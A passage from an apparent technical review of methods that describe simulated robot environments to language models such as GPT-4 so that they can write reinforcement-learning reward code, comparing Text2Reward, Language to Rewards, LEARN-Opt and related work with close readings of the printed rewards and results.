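The few-shot reward avoids that error. Its prompt was the same except for one added example. Xie and colleagues keep a pool of task sentences paired with working reward code. For a new task, they find the most similar sentence in the pool with an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. They then add that sentence and its code to the prompt. They use only one example because prompt length is limited, and they exclude the expert reward for the task itself so that GPT-4 can't copy it.

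They present the examples as a way to help GPT-4 with an unfamiliar kind of programming, but each example is also a second description of the environment. It contains names that work, thresholds that suit the simulator, and another designer's view of which variables matter.

The printed code shows that GPT-4 borrowed heavily from these examples. In the few-shot Lift Cube reward, the vector from gripper to cube is called `tcp_to_obj_pos`. The abbreviation "tcp" doesn't appear in the class summary, but the expert reward for Pick Cube uses the same name. That reward also gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, and treats the robot as still when no joint moves faster than 0.2. The few-shot Lift Cube reward has all three numbers, so the stillness condition, which GPT-4 had missed in its zero-shot attempt, almost certainly came from the example. The correction for the cube's half-size isn't in the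 Pick Cube reward, so GPT-4 may have worked that out itself.

GPT-4's few-shot reward for Pick Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same weights the expert uses in Lift Cube. Xie and colleagues point out that this reward outperformed the expert's Pick Cube reward, which has a similar structure but different weights, and conclude that language models can tune such numbers. The printed code suggests that GPT-4 instead copied the weights from the neighbouring task and they happened to work well.

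An example from the wrong kind of task can make the reward worse. For Turn Faucet, the few-shot reward is close to the Pick Cube reward with a handle in place of the cube. A robot can turn a faucet by pushing it, but this reward gives credit for partial turning only if the robot is grasping the handle. Without a grasp, turning gets no credit until the handle has reached its target and the robot is nearly still. The expert reward and GPT-4's zero-shot reward both give credit for partial turning with or without a grasp. The few-shot reward also measures the distance to a single reference point on the handle, as one would for a cube, whereas the zero-shot reward uses the point cloud. The zero-shot reward did better on this task, and Xie and colleagues say this is because it allows one-sided gripper actions.

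Their other example of this problem is Open Cabinet Door. They write that the few-shot reward learned more slowly because it omitted a key term, the door's change of position. The sample they print does have such a term, though: until the door reaches its target, the reward includes twice the difference between the door's position and the target. Perhaps the explanation refers to another sample. It would be an easy omission to make, because several lines of the printed reward, down to the comments, match the expert reward for Push Chair, and pushing a chair doesn't involve a joint that has to reach a target. (The door and drawer tasks share practically the same expert reward, which may be why the search passed over the drawer.)

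The same few-shot reward still did better than the expert's on the door task. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the reward also omitting the final stage, in which the robot steadies the open door. Without that stage, the policy has less to learn and finishes the task slightly differently. This is an improvement only if the door doesn't need to stay still.

### The robot that would not let go

In Text2Reward, when the first reward fails, a person watches videos of the trained policy and describes what went wrong. The next prompt combines that description with the old code. Xie and colleagues tested this on Stack Cube, where single attempts failed to solve the task reliably. They acted as the users themselves and gave two rounds of feedback, looking only at videos and learning curves.

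They print the whole exchange for one reward. With the first version, the robot put cube A on cube B and didn't let go. This is unsurprising, because holding the cube in place earned about 3 per step: 1 for being close to it, 1 for the grasp and up to 1 for the placement. Releasing it successfully earned 5. But if the cube slipped or was still moving when the fingers opened, the robot earned only the reward for being close to it, which was at most 1. Early in training, most attempts to let go would have lost reward.

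The user wrote that the robot should release the cube after stacking it. GPT-4 changed the reward to give about 5 for a stacked cube that the robot is still holding and 10 for one that it has released. The new policy succeeded only some of the time. One possible reason is a penalty of 3 that GPT-4 added for holding cube A once it is on cube B. The penalty applies as soon as the cube arrives, but the main bonus applies only once the cube is static, so the reward drops from about 3 to about 0 when the robot gets the cube to the right place.

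After the second round, in which the user asked for a denser reward, GPT-4 used `gripper_openness` for the first time, although the class summary had listed this variable from the beginning. The new code adds a bonus if cube A is static on cube B, the robot isn't grasping cube A, and the gripper is more than half open.

The `gripper_openness` variable never affects the reward, so this isn't an example of feedback leading the model to make good use of a described variable. An earlier line already checks whether cube A is static on cube B and not grasped, and if so, the function gives the reward of 10 and ends. When the code reaches the test of `gripper_openness`, the robot must therefore be grasping the cube, which makes the bonus impossible. Xie and colleagues don't comment on this. Two other additions do change the reward. The robot gets 1 extra for holding the cube on the way to its destination,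 and it gets a reward for moving its empty hand toward the place where the cube should go.

Starting from few-shot rewards, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate on Stack Cube from zero to about one, averaged over three samples. Zero-shot rewards improved less. But a variable's appearance in a successful reward is weak evidence that the policy needed it. To find out whether it did, researchers have to trace the code or remove the variable and train again.

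Feedback can also resolve ambiguities in the task that a list of variables can't. When GPT-4 was asked to make Ant lie down, it wrote a reward that trained Ant to lie the wrong way up. The instruction hadn't specified which way Ant should face, and the user clarified this in one sentence.

### How well it works

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on seven tasks from ManiSkill2 and ten from MetaWorld, another benchmark of robot-arm tasks. On 13 of these 17 tasks, policies trained with GPT-4's rewards were comparable to or better than those trained with the expert rewards. The comparison covered both final success rate and learning speed, and on four tasks the generated reward was better than the expert reward on at least one measure. They averaged each learning curve over five training seeds but didn't define how close two curves must be to count as comparable.

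Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and kept them fixed for GPT-4's, which favored the expert rewards. They also did not search among candidate rewards, whereas Eureka used the fitness function to select the best of up to 400. GPT-4 revised its rewards only to fix crashes, so these results are better evidence than Eureka's of what a model can do with a description alone, although for the few-shot results on ManiSkill2 it also had an expert-written example.

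In the locomotion tasks, Hopper learned to move forward and to flip in both directions, and Ant learned to move forward, lie down and wave a leg. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100% over 100 attempts per task. These tasks had no expert rewards to compare with and no automatic fitness function. Xie and colleagues watched videos of the attempts and agreed on which ones succeeded, so the success rates depend on how strict they were.

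GPT-4 was an important part of the result. On MetaWorld, with the same kind of prompt, Code Llama had moderate success and Llama 2 usually did worse. Both models are now old, and the gap mainly shows that a good class summary did not make up for a weak model. The project's repository, which Xie and colleagues released in October 2023, trains with the stored GPT-4 reward code by default, so others can repeat the training without generating new rewards.

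### The cost of writing the summary

One drawback is that an expert has to write the summary. Xie and colleagues assign this to the environment's developers and don't report how long it takes. Classes such as `RigidObject` should carry over to new tasks in the same simulator, but each task still needs its own `BaseEnv`, and a new robot needs a new class. Someone must also make sure that every name works when the reward code runs.

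The summary also reflects the expert's knowledge of the tasks. Every variable in the expert's Lift Cube reward except `goal_height` is in the published listing. This is natural, because lifting a cube requires these variables, but it means that much of the selection was done before GPT-4 received the list. Text2Reward's results therefore show that GPT-4 can combine well-chosen variables, but they are weaker evidence that it could have picked those variables out of a whole simulator.

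The published classes also leave out three things that the experts' rewards use. The expert's Turn Faucet reward compares the handle's angle with its angle at the previous step, which it stores in `last_angle_diff`. The expert's cabinet rewards use a list of suitable ways to grasp the handle and a method that measures how far a point is from the handle's surface, both of which appear in the reposted prompt. GPT-4's rewards for these tasks use none of the three, and at least for the cabinet door they weren't necessary.

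Xie and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, that "the symbolic space may not cover all aspects of the reward." A class summary can include only what someone has defined as a named quantity. They suggest combining reward code with neural networks that evaluate what code can't express.

Later work still uses this format, but it has not become standard. Some newer systems give the model the working code of a base class and ask it to write a subclass containing the reward terms, so the code serves as the description. Others keep a Python description of the environment but use automatic feedback instead of a person watching the videos.

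The main drawback of the summary is that a person has to write it. *Hyperagents* hints that a model might be able to do this instead, since its best agent had added a list of valid environment attributes to its own prompt. But that list doesn't include anything like `check_grasp`, which requires someone to decide first what counts as a grasp.

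## Giving the model a fixed set of reward functions to call

A model given a class summary still writes the reward's arithmetic. In Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues, engineers write the arithmetic instead. GPT-4 gets a short list of functions, each of which sets one or more finished terms of the reward, and it answers with a handful of calls to them. People describe what a robot should achieve, such as standing up, and rarely how hard each motor should push. The method uses rewards as the link because a language model can fill in a reward from a sentence, and a controller can turn that reward into movement.

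### From an instruction to a motion

GPT-4 works in two steps. In the first, which Yu and colleagues call the *Motion Descriptor*, it fills in an English template. The template for a four-legged robot has lines for the tilt and height of the torso, the direction it faces, and where or how fast it moves, plus optional lines for each foot. Each blank takes either a number, with a default provided, or a choice from a list. Rules below the template forbid extra lines and give a few facts, for example that the torso is about 0.3 metres high when the robot stands on four feet and 0.65 metres when it stands on two.

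In the second step, called the *Reward Coder*, GPT-4 turns the completed text into Python. The prompt for this step contains the available functions, a sample answer that shows the format, and more rules. If the user asks the robot to stand upright like a human, the code should call the torso function with a height of 0.65 metres and a pitch of 90 degrees.

A program called MuJoCo MPC then produces the motion. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, which the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes as generating a sequence of actions over a limited horizon to minimise a cost. The controller simulates the near future, looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. This requires no training run, so the user sees the robot move straight away, but the controller needs a physics model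 of the robot and its surroundings for as long as the robot is acting.

### What a term computes

The reward always has the same form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is a *residual*, which is zero when the robot achieves the term's goal. The parameter $\psi_i$ is usually a target value. The norm $n_i$ turns the residual into a nonnegative number that is smallest when the residual is zero, and $w_i$ is a nonnegative weight. The sum has a minus sign in front, so the best possible reward is 0.

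For body height, the residual is $h - \psi$, the actual height minus the desired height. If the robot stands on four feet at 0.3 metres and the target is 0.65, the residual is −0.35. With the default weight of 1.0, the term is −0.35 using the plain norm, as in the example in the paper's main text, or −0.1225 using the squared norm, as in the appendix. The squared version is probably right, because Yu and colleagues require a twice-differentiable norm and the plain distance is not differentiable at zero.

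Standing up also involves torso pitch, which has a default weight of 0.6. A level torso is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, away from upright, so the pitch term is −0.6 × 1.57², or about −1.48, which is twelve times the height term. Yu and colleagues chose the weights to give the terms roughly equal magnitudes, but no single set of weights can do that for every target. The imbalance probably does little harm here, since a torso that tips upright also rises.

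GPT-4 could not have corrected it anyway, because none of the functions that Yu and colleagues print has an argument for a weight. They write that the language model modulates the weights as well as the targets, but according to the appendix, it can adjust a term's parameters or set its weight to zero to disable it. So GPT-4 chose the active terms and their targets, while the engineers decided how much each term counted.

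### No function, no variable

These are the functions that set reward terms in the two printed prompts. The first three belong to the four-legged robot and the other four to a robot arm with a five-fingered hand.

| Function | What the model fills in |
|---|---|
| `set_torso_targets` | Height, pitch and roll; a location or a velocity; a heading or a turning speed |
| `set_feet_pos_parameters` | A foot, and how far to lift it, extend it forward and move it inward |
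| `set_feet_stepping_parameters` | A foot, its stepping frequency, its share of time in the air, its timing and the size of its swing |
| `set_l2_distance_reward` | Two names from a list of nine, such as the palm and the apple, to bring together |
| `set_obj_orientation_reward` | An object and its rotation about one axis |
| `set_obj_z_position_reward` | An object and its height |
| `set_joint_fraction_reward` | The drawer or the faucet, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open) |

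None of these functions returns a state variable. The code can set a reward for the apple being near the bowl, but it can't look up where the apple is and calculate something from it. The rules also forbid GPT-4 from inventing functions, importing any library except NumPy, or calculating the position or direction of an object.

The model therefore can't write a reward for a state variable that has no function, however much it knows about robots. The four-legged robot has twelve joints, but no function covers joint angles or motor forces. If a user asked for bent knees, GPT-4 could only approximate this through the height of the torso and the positions of the feet. The robot hand has 20 joints, but the list of names includes only its palm. In one printed session, a user told the robot to let go of an apple in a drawer and move its hand away. GPT-4 responded with a single term that draws the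 palm to its resting position. It had no way to reward opening the fingers, so whether the apple stayed in the drawer depended on the controller.

The model can't use a term that the engineers have already written unless it has a function that sets it. For example, the list of residuals for the arm includes one that moves an object to a chosen horizontal position, with a default weight of 5, but no function in the printed prompt sets it.

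A short list of functions still needs accurate documentation. The prompt for the four-legged robot calls a hind foot `back_left` in the notes on one function and `rear_left` in the notes on another, while the sample answer uses `back_left` with both functions. If the program accepts only one of these names, following the notes would mean passing the wrong name to one of the functions.

When a new need comes up, an engineer has to add a function. Yu and colleagues had to do this when they moved the system to a real arm for pushing and grasping, because MuJoCo MPC had produced movements that were too violent for the hardware. They wrote an extra term, `set_sim2real_regularization_reward()`, which penalizes the hand and the joints for exceeding certain speeds, discourages fast movement of the object, and encourages the gripper to open when it is far from the object and close when it is near.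 The function uses joint speeds and the gripper's opening, which GPT-4 could not otherwise use. It also contains conditions, which GPT-4 can't write itself because the reward formula is a sum. Engineers can put almost anything inside a function, which the model can then call but not change.

### Seventeen tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on nine tasks for the four-legged robot, such as rolling over and spinning with lifted paws, and eight for the arm, such as flipping an object and opening a drawer. GPT-4 wrote ten responses per task, and the controller ran each 50 times. The system reliably handled about 90% of the tasks, while Code as Policies handled 50%. In that earlier method, the language model writes a program that calls ready-made skills, such as walking at a given speed or moving the palm to a given position. It did well on tasks close to one of these skills,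 such as touching an object, or close to an example in its prompt, such as sitting down.

This comparison is good evidence that reward terms combine into more behaviors than ready-made skills do. But because both methods use a fixed set of functions, it doesn't show how a fixed set compares with reward code that the model writes freely. The engineers also wrote the functions for the same two robots they tested, and the functions fit the test tasks closely, with one for lifting a foot and another for opening a drawer or faucet. The 90% therefore partly reflects how well the engineers anticipated the tasks.

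They also ran the Reward Coder without the Motion Descriptor. It managed some tasks but failed on those that take more reasoning. When asked to open the drawer, it often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. One printed answer for the faucet has the same fault. It only includes the call that sets the faucet to open, while the full system's answers also bring the palm to the faucet's handle.

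Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the language model's knowledge of motion, which the template helps to draw out. The template may also have supplied some of the answer. The first line of the arm template is for naming the object the palm should move close to. Unlike most of the other lines, it isn't marked as optional, so GPT-4 has to choose an object. Similarly, the Motion Descriptor's prompt gives the robot's height on two feet, 0.65 metres, while the Reward Coder's printed prompt gives only its height on four. Removing the Motion Descriptor therefore removes both a thinking step and part of the environment description, and the test doesn't show which loss mattered more.

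Some of the remaining failures came from the controller rather than the reward. Given the right reward, the controller succeeded almost every time on most tasks, but it was less reliable at standing on two feet and at setting a banana upright.

### Rebuilding the method for reinforcement learning

Eureka and Text2Reward both used Language to Rewards as a baseline, and both reported that its fixed functions limited it. Each built its own version of the baseline and trained policies with reinforcement learning instead of using MPC. Text2Reward explains that designing the physics model for MPC takes a lot of additional expert labor, but accepts that rewards of this kind work well for many tasks when the MPC is well designed. Replacing MPC could easily affect the result, because a controller that plans with a physics model can predict that a sequence of movements leads to a distant target, while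 a learning agent has to find the target by trial and error, and a bare distance term may give it too little guidance.

Ma and colleagues wrote a separate template and set of functions for each of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, and one shared set for the twenty two-handed tasks. They modelled the functions on the terms of the expert reward where they could, and they point out that this gives the baseline an advantage. But they weighted all the terms equally, whereas Yu and colleagues had set default weights by hand. They also replaced numerical targets with relations between two named things, such as an object and its goal, because these environments keep changing the target during training.

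This version kept up with Eureka on tasks with few variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but fell far behind on the high-dimensional tasks. It also did worse than Eureka's first round, when both methods had generated the same number of rewards, so Eureka's later rounds can't explain the whole gap.

Ma and colleagues print two of the baseline's rewards. The reward for the Humanoid, which has to run as fast as possible, consists of three calls that set the torso height to 1.1, the speed to 3.6 and the angle to the target to 0. Its human normalised score is 0.0, the same as that of a policy trained directly on the fitness function, so the robot may still have moved a little.

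The printed formulas suggest two reasons for this, neither of which Ma and colleagues discuss. The speed term is $-\lvert \lVert v_{xy} \rVert - 3.6 \rvert$, where $v_{xy}$ is the horizontal velocity, and it is highest at 3.6 metres per second. A robot running at 5 would get −1.4, the same as one running at 2.2. GPT-4 could have expressed "as fast as possible" by setting an impossibly high target, but it chose 3.6.

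The other possible reason is that all three terms are negative or zero. A robot that stands still at the right height and faces the right way gets −3.6 at every step. If it falls, the episode ends and so do the penalties. Early in training, an agent may therefore get a higher total reward by falling over quickly than by staying up and learning to run. A predictive controller plans over a set number of steps, so falling doesn't end the penalties early. If this explanation is right, the failure comes partly from moving the formula from predictive control to reinforcement learning, and a constant bonus for staying upright might have helped.

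The other printed reward, for pouring water from a kettle, succeeded 7% of the time. It contains six distance terms: one between the two handles, one between the kettle's spout and the bucket's handle, and four that bring the palms and thumbs to the handles. The expert reward succeeded only 11% of the time until Eureka revised it without adding any inputs. The six terms use nearly all the kinds of quantity in that revision, so a lack of variables probably doesn't explain the 7%. The reward more likely did poorly because it combined the terms as plain distances with equal weights, and perhaps because GPT-4 chose to bring the two handles together.

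### Missing variables and missing program forms

Ma and colleagues blame the baseline's results on a lack of expressivity, which covers two restrictions. A fixed set of functions limits which variables a reward can use. It also limits what the reward can do with them, because the formula only adds terms together.

The restriction on variables limited the experiments of Xie and colleagues before any training. They could apply Language to Rewards to only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, where it did about as well as GPT-4's zero-shot rewards. The method represents each object as a single point, and none of its functions could use a point cloud, which an object like an office chair needs. A fixed set could include such a function. For example, an engineer could write one that computes the distance from the gripper to the nearest point on a surface, and the model could call it without handling the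 point cloud. A single point was also enough for the faucet and the drawer that Yu and colleagues used, although they had MPC to find the motion.

Xie and colleagues examined the other restriction by removing all the if-else statements from the expert rewards for six ManiSkill2 tasks, leaving a plain sum of terms. The rewards could still use point clouds, so the variables stayed available and only the form of the program changed. The stripped rewards did about as well as GPT-4's zero-shot rewards on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, but failed on three harder tasks.

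In Stack Cube, the robot did not release the cube, which illustrates why a sum of reward terms can fail. A term that always rewards grasping encourages the robot to keep holding the cube at the end, and a term that always penalizes grasping gives it less incentive to pick the cube up. The reward needs a condition, or an equivalent such as multiplying two terms, so that grasping raises the reward early in the task and lowers it at the end.

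The stripped test still removes more than the conditions. In the expert reward for opening a cabinet drawer, for example, the if statements contain the bonuses for completing each stage, so removing them also removes the bonuses. Xie and colleagues don't mention adjusting the remaining weights. Their conclusion that harder tasks need staged rewards is plausible, but a sum designed to work without stages might have done better than a staged reward with its if statements removed.

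Yu and colleagues list the lack of rewards that vary over time among their method's limitations. The stepping function is a small exception, because it moves a foot's target up and down in a cycle. In their longer demonstration, the user supplied the stages by telling the robot to open the drawer, then put the apple in, then let go, and then close the drawer. GPT-4 cleared the old reward and wrote a new one for each instruction. In free-form code, an if statement would have supplied these stages.

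*Residual Reward Models* (2025) includes the opposite arrangement, in which the language model gets few variables but complete freedom in how it writes the program. The paper uses the model's reward as a starting point for learning from human preferences. For a simulated two-legged walker, the model could use only two constants, for the standing height and the walking speed, and four functions that read physical quantities. It correctly picked forward velocity, uprightness and torso height. But it added its terms together, although it was free to multiply them as the benchmark's own reward does, so a walker that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum reward.

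| Test | Variables | Form of the reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Ma and colleagues | Mostly those behind the expert's terms | Equally weighted sum | Comparable on simple tasks, far behind on high-dimensional ones |
| Baseline of Xie and colleagues | One point per object | Sum | Applicable to two ManiSkill2 tasks |
| Stripped expert rewards of Xie and colleagues | All of the expert's, including point clouds | Sum | As good as zero-shot on three tasks, failed on three |
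| Walker in *Residual Reward Models* | Four readings and two constants | Free | Right variables, but standing still gets half the maximum |

Only the stripped rewards give direct evidence about one restriction without the other, and they come from expert code rather than from a model calling functions. These comparisons lack an experiment in which the same model, with the same variables, tasks and optimizer, writes rewards once by calling fixed functions and once in free code.

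MPC doesn't require a fixed set of functions either. In *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the entire cost function for a controller that samples possible actions. Its instructions are to include weighted terms and, if the task has several phases, to work out subgoals and a score for progress through them. The smooth formula of Language to Rewards suits one of the two planners that Yu and colleagues used, a second-order method. They chose it for the four-legged robot because it produces smoother and more accurate motions. For the arm, they used a sampling planner, which works better with rewards that aren't smooth.

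### Why engineers still fix the vocabulary

Yu and colleagues argue that the restriction improves stability. A model that can only call known functions produces short, predictable code. Engineers can test each term before the model uses it, and a program can reject any call to a function that isn't on the list.

Corrections are also quick. In another demonstration, a user taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions. One told GPT-4 to stop controlling the height of the front paws. After the robot's first moonwalk was wrong, another explained that it should walk backward at half a metre per second while its feet swing as if they were moving forward. The functions already had arguments for both changes. In Text2Reward, a user must wait for a new policy to train before seeing the effect of a correction. Here the result is immediate because of MPC, and the fixed functions only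 make the code change small and easy to check.

Later driving systems use the same idea but let the language model set numbers that Language to Rewards left to the engineers. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), a language model changes the cost weights and constraints of a car's predictive controller in response to instructions such as "Reverse the car!" The prompt includes the cost formula, a list of parameters with their exact names, permitted ranges and default values, and an instruction not to create new parameters. The system also retrieves stored examples of which adjustments suit which instructions.

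*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further in protecting the controller from bad numbers. The language model reads a plain description of how each of six cost terms affects the driving, reasons about the user's request, and gives each term a whole number. The program divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by a constant an expert chose for that term. If the model doubles every number, the weights stay the same. If it raises one from 5 to 10 and leaves the others at 5, that term gets about 1.71 times its normal weight and the others about 0.86. The model can therefore shift the emphasis between terms, but it can't scale up all the weights together. It also can't respond to a request that none of the six terms covers.

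*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed vocabulary can include stages. The system gives an AI agent a library of operators for robot manipulation, such as aligning two axes or moving something in a direction. To open a drawer, the agent applies these operators to the drawer and its handle and arranges the results in ordered stages. Software turns each result into a cost for MPC, a test of whether the robot has satisfied it, and a cost for reinforcement learning. The robot advances to the next stage only when it passes all the tests for the current one. The order of the stages therefore acts as an if statement, and the agent doesn't have to write the condition in code.

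Before any learning starts, MPC tries the program out in simulation, and a separate rule decides whether the task has succeeded. For the drawer, the rule measures how far it has opened. The system accepts the program only if at least one attempt succeeds and no attempt is a *false completion*, in which the program declares success and the rule disagrees. After that, the agent can't change what the program asks for. It can adjust how strongly a learned correction may alter the robot's movements, and it can adjust the weights $w_j$ in the progress score for a stage,

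$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the learning cost of one requirement. With two requirements at costs of 0.2 and 0.6, equal weights give a score of 0.6, and weights of 3 and 1 give 0.7. The new weights change what the robot concentrates on but leave the conditions for finishing the stage alone. The reward also pays only for progress beyond the best score so far in that stage, so a robot can't keep collecting it by holding a convenient pose, as the walker could.

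Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 82.03% on nine multi-stage tasks, well above the learned baselines. The robot also learns from successful MPC attempts before reinforcement learning begins, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of the vocabulary alone. The result still shows that the failures of stripped rewards on harder tasks don't rule out using fixed functions there, if engineers build the stages into the surrounding system.

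## Giving the model plain text, or a list of variables that changes during the search

All the methods covered so far require someone to read the simulator's code or write new code around it. That isn't always possible. A company may keep its code private, the relevant parts of a large game's code may be in too many files, and a physical machine has no program that calculates its next state. In these cases, a designer can describe the system in ordinary sentences, or list its variables without showing how the program computes them.

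In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls present LEARN-Opt, which works from a text description of the system and a one-sentence statement of the task. They argue that text suits experts who know a machine well but don't program. LEARN-Opt also replaces the human-written fitness function with measures of success it derives itself, so its results reflect changes to both the description and the evaluation.

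### What the text contains

The simplest description is for Cartpole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The description begins with a paragraph on the system and its goal, followed by lists of the actions, the observations, the starting state and the conditions that end an episode. Observations 0 and 1 are the pole's position and velocity, and observations 2 and 3 are the cart's.

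For the four-legged Ant, Cardenoso and Caarls print both their text description and the function that assembles the observation in Isaac Lab, the simulator they used. Both cover the same 36 numbers in the same order, so the two can be compared line by line.

| Information about the Ant | Observation code | Text description |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the torso | `torso_position[:, 2]` | Torso position on the z-axis, explained as height |
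| Forward speed | One of three unlabelled numbers in `vel_loc` | The x velocity, labelled as forward speed |
| Turning speeds | Multiplied by a scale factor | No mention of the scale factor |
| Joint positions | One name, `dof_pos_scaled`, for all eight | Eight joints, each with a name |
| Which way is forward | Absent | The positive x direction |
| End of an episode | Absent | Torso below 0.31, or after 15 seconds |
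| Names that work in a program | Present | Absent |

The text includes more of the physical meaning, such as the forward direction and the minimum torso height, which Eureka's Humanoid extract also lacked. The code gives names and scaling more exactly.

Some of this information came from source code, which the method is meant to work without. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, and added details from the code of the Isaac Lab simulator. All five of their test tasks run in Isaac Lab, so they have not yet tried the method on a physical system or on one whose code is unavailable.

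Handwritten text can also contain mistakes that would cause an error in a program. The Humanoid description gives the observation length as 36, apparently left over from the Ant, but the quantities it lists add up to 75.

The descriptions also include advice about the task. In the Franka cabinet task, a robot arm has to open a drawer, and the description states that the arm should move to the drawer and grasp it. It also states that the drawer counts as open when its joint position passes 0.35, the threshold in the human-written measure of success. The model therefore gets the success condition in words, although LEARN-Opt withholds the measure itself.

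### From words to an array

Reward code can use a variable called "forward speed" only if something links that name to a number in the running program. In LEARN-Opt, a language model called the *mapping agent* reads the text description and lists the variable name for each position in the state and action arrays. Another language model gets this map, the full description and the task, and writes a batch of reward functions. Simple tests check that each one runs and returns output of the right shape and type. If a test fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

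Isaac Lab then trains a policy on each reward and records its states and actions in a table, with column names taken from the map. To judge the policies, a *planner* works out from the text what good behavior would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A *coder* writes one Python function to compute the measurement and another to rank the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this to make three independent judges, which vote on the best reward. The winner and its scores go into the prompt for the next round.

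With this design, the variables described to the model are nearly the same as those its code can call, and both match the policy's observation. Neither the reward nor the judges can use anything outside that observation. Sharing the map also creates a risk that Cardenoso and Caarls don't discuss. If the mapping agent swapped the labels for the pole's and cart's positions, the reward would train the policy to keep the cart centred, the judges would measure the same mislabelled column, and the score would look excellent. A separately written fitness function would expose the mistake.

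### LEARN-Opt against Eureka

Cardenoso and Caarls ran each method ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model gpt-4.1-nano. LEARN-Opt and Eureka both searched for five rounds with eight candidates per round. Eureka used the observation code and a human-written measure for each task. A third method, LEARN-Opt with metrics, kept LEARN-Opt's text description but selected rewards with the same human-written measures as Eureka.

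The table gives the results from retraining the final rewards with four random seeds that the search had not used. Each cell shows the best of the ten runs, then the average.

| Task and measure | Expert reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt with metrics | LEARN-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.38 / 6.88 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
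| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 7.49 / 7.01 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.14 / 4.53 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Franka cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

On every task, all three versions produced a worse average result than the expert reward, though the difference was negligible for LEARN-Opt with metrics on the Ant. Cardenoso and Caarls write that the average candidate fails, where a candidate is the final product of a whole search. A designer who runs the complete method once should therefore expect a worse reward than the one that came with the task. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the method several times and keeping the best result.

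Their claim that LEARN-Opt matches or beats Eureka also depends on taking the best of ten runs. LEARN-Opt leads on Cartpole, the Ant and the cabinet when judged by the best run, but Eureka has the better average on Cartpole, the quadcopter and the Ant. Many of these differences in average are small compared with the spread between runs. The researchers also used the human-written measures to identify the best run, so someone without such measures would need another way to choose among the ten rewards.

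The two versions of LEARN-Opt use the same description and search, so comparing them isolates the effect of the evaluation. Human-written measures improved the average on the Ant from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the quadcopter's average distance from 0.75 to 0.46. They made almost no difference on the Humanoid or the cabinet, and the Cartpole average got worse. The self-made measures also relied slightly on the human-written ones, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the number of judges and the number of measurements per judge by checking how often the judges agreed with the human-written measures on three of the five tasks.

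Eureka and LEARN-Opt with metrics use the same measures, so the evaluation can't explain the difference in their results. Cardenoso and Caarls treat this as a comparison of the two search procedures, but the environment description differs too. The methods also differ in the mapping step, the tests that send errors back for repair, and the use of a continuous conversation across rounds.

The cabinet task gives the best hint that the description matters. Eureka averaged 0.07 on it, while the text-based versions averaged 0.16 and 0.15, so the improvement barely depends on who wrote the measure. After inspecting the inputs, Cardenoso and Caarls blamed a mismatch between the task sentence and the source code. They don't specify the mismatch, but one possibility is that the sentence asks for an open cabinet door while the robot has to open a drawer. The text description uses both "door" and "drawer"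 for the same part, and also describes the grasp and the threshold. If that mismatch is the cause, a better task sentence might have helped Eureka as much as switching from code to text.

A clean test would be to rerun LEARN-Opt with the observation code in place of the text, changing nothing else. The Ant would be a good task for it, since its text and code descriptions already cover the same numbers.

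LEARN-Opt's rewards also adapted to the random seed used during the search. Its best reward for the cabinet task kept the drawer open for 82% of the steps with that seed but 52% with new ones. Larger models didn't remove the variation between runs. Cardenoso and Caarls tried six other setups, including models from Google and Alibaba. In nearly all of them, the average reward was still worse than the expert's.

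### A racing game described by its data fields

*Gran Turismo 7* is a realistic racing game whose code doesn't fit in a prompt. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* argues that few environments, even simulated ones, are contained in one file or class. Its prompt includes Python classes that list the game's state and action variables, with a name, a type and comments for each field, but no code for how cars move or collide. For these, the researchers rely on the language model's general knowledge of physics and racing. They acknowledge in a footnote that they put effort into naming and commenting the fields properly.

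This resembles Text2Reward's class summary without the ready-made methods. The paper prints the prompts with a placeholder where the classes go, so readers can't check which variables GPT-4o had. The prompts do show that the reward code receives the current observation, the previous one and an object for the track when it runs. It can therefore measure a change between two steps, but probably not a longer pattern unless the observation itself contains history. The expert reward for GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, uses such a pattern when it penalizes changing steering direction many times within a short period.

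An informal count of 200 generated rewards gives indirect evidence about the variables. All of the rewards had terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward. Terms for smooth driving appeared in 91%, clean overtaking in 59%, staying near the centre of the track in 55%, and closing the gap to the car ahead in only 8.5%. The variables must have allowed the model to calculate all of these in some form.

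The task was to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the system trained policies on five of them. A model that can process video chose the best policy, and a person wrote comments on it for the next round. In test races, the agent started last against 19 game-controlled cars. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

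| Version | Runs within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
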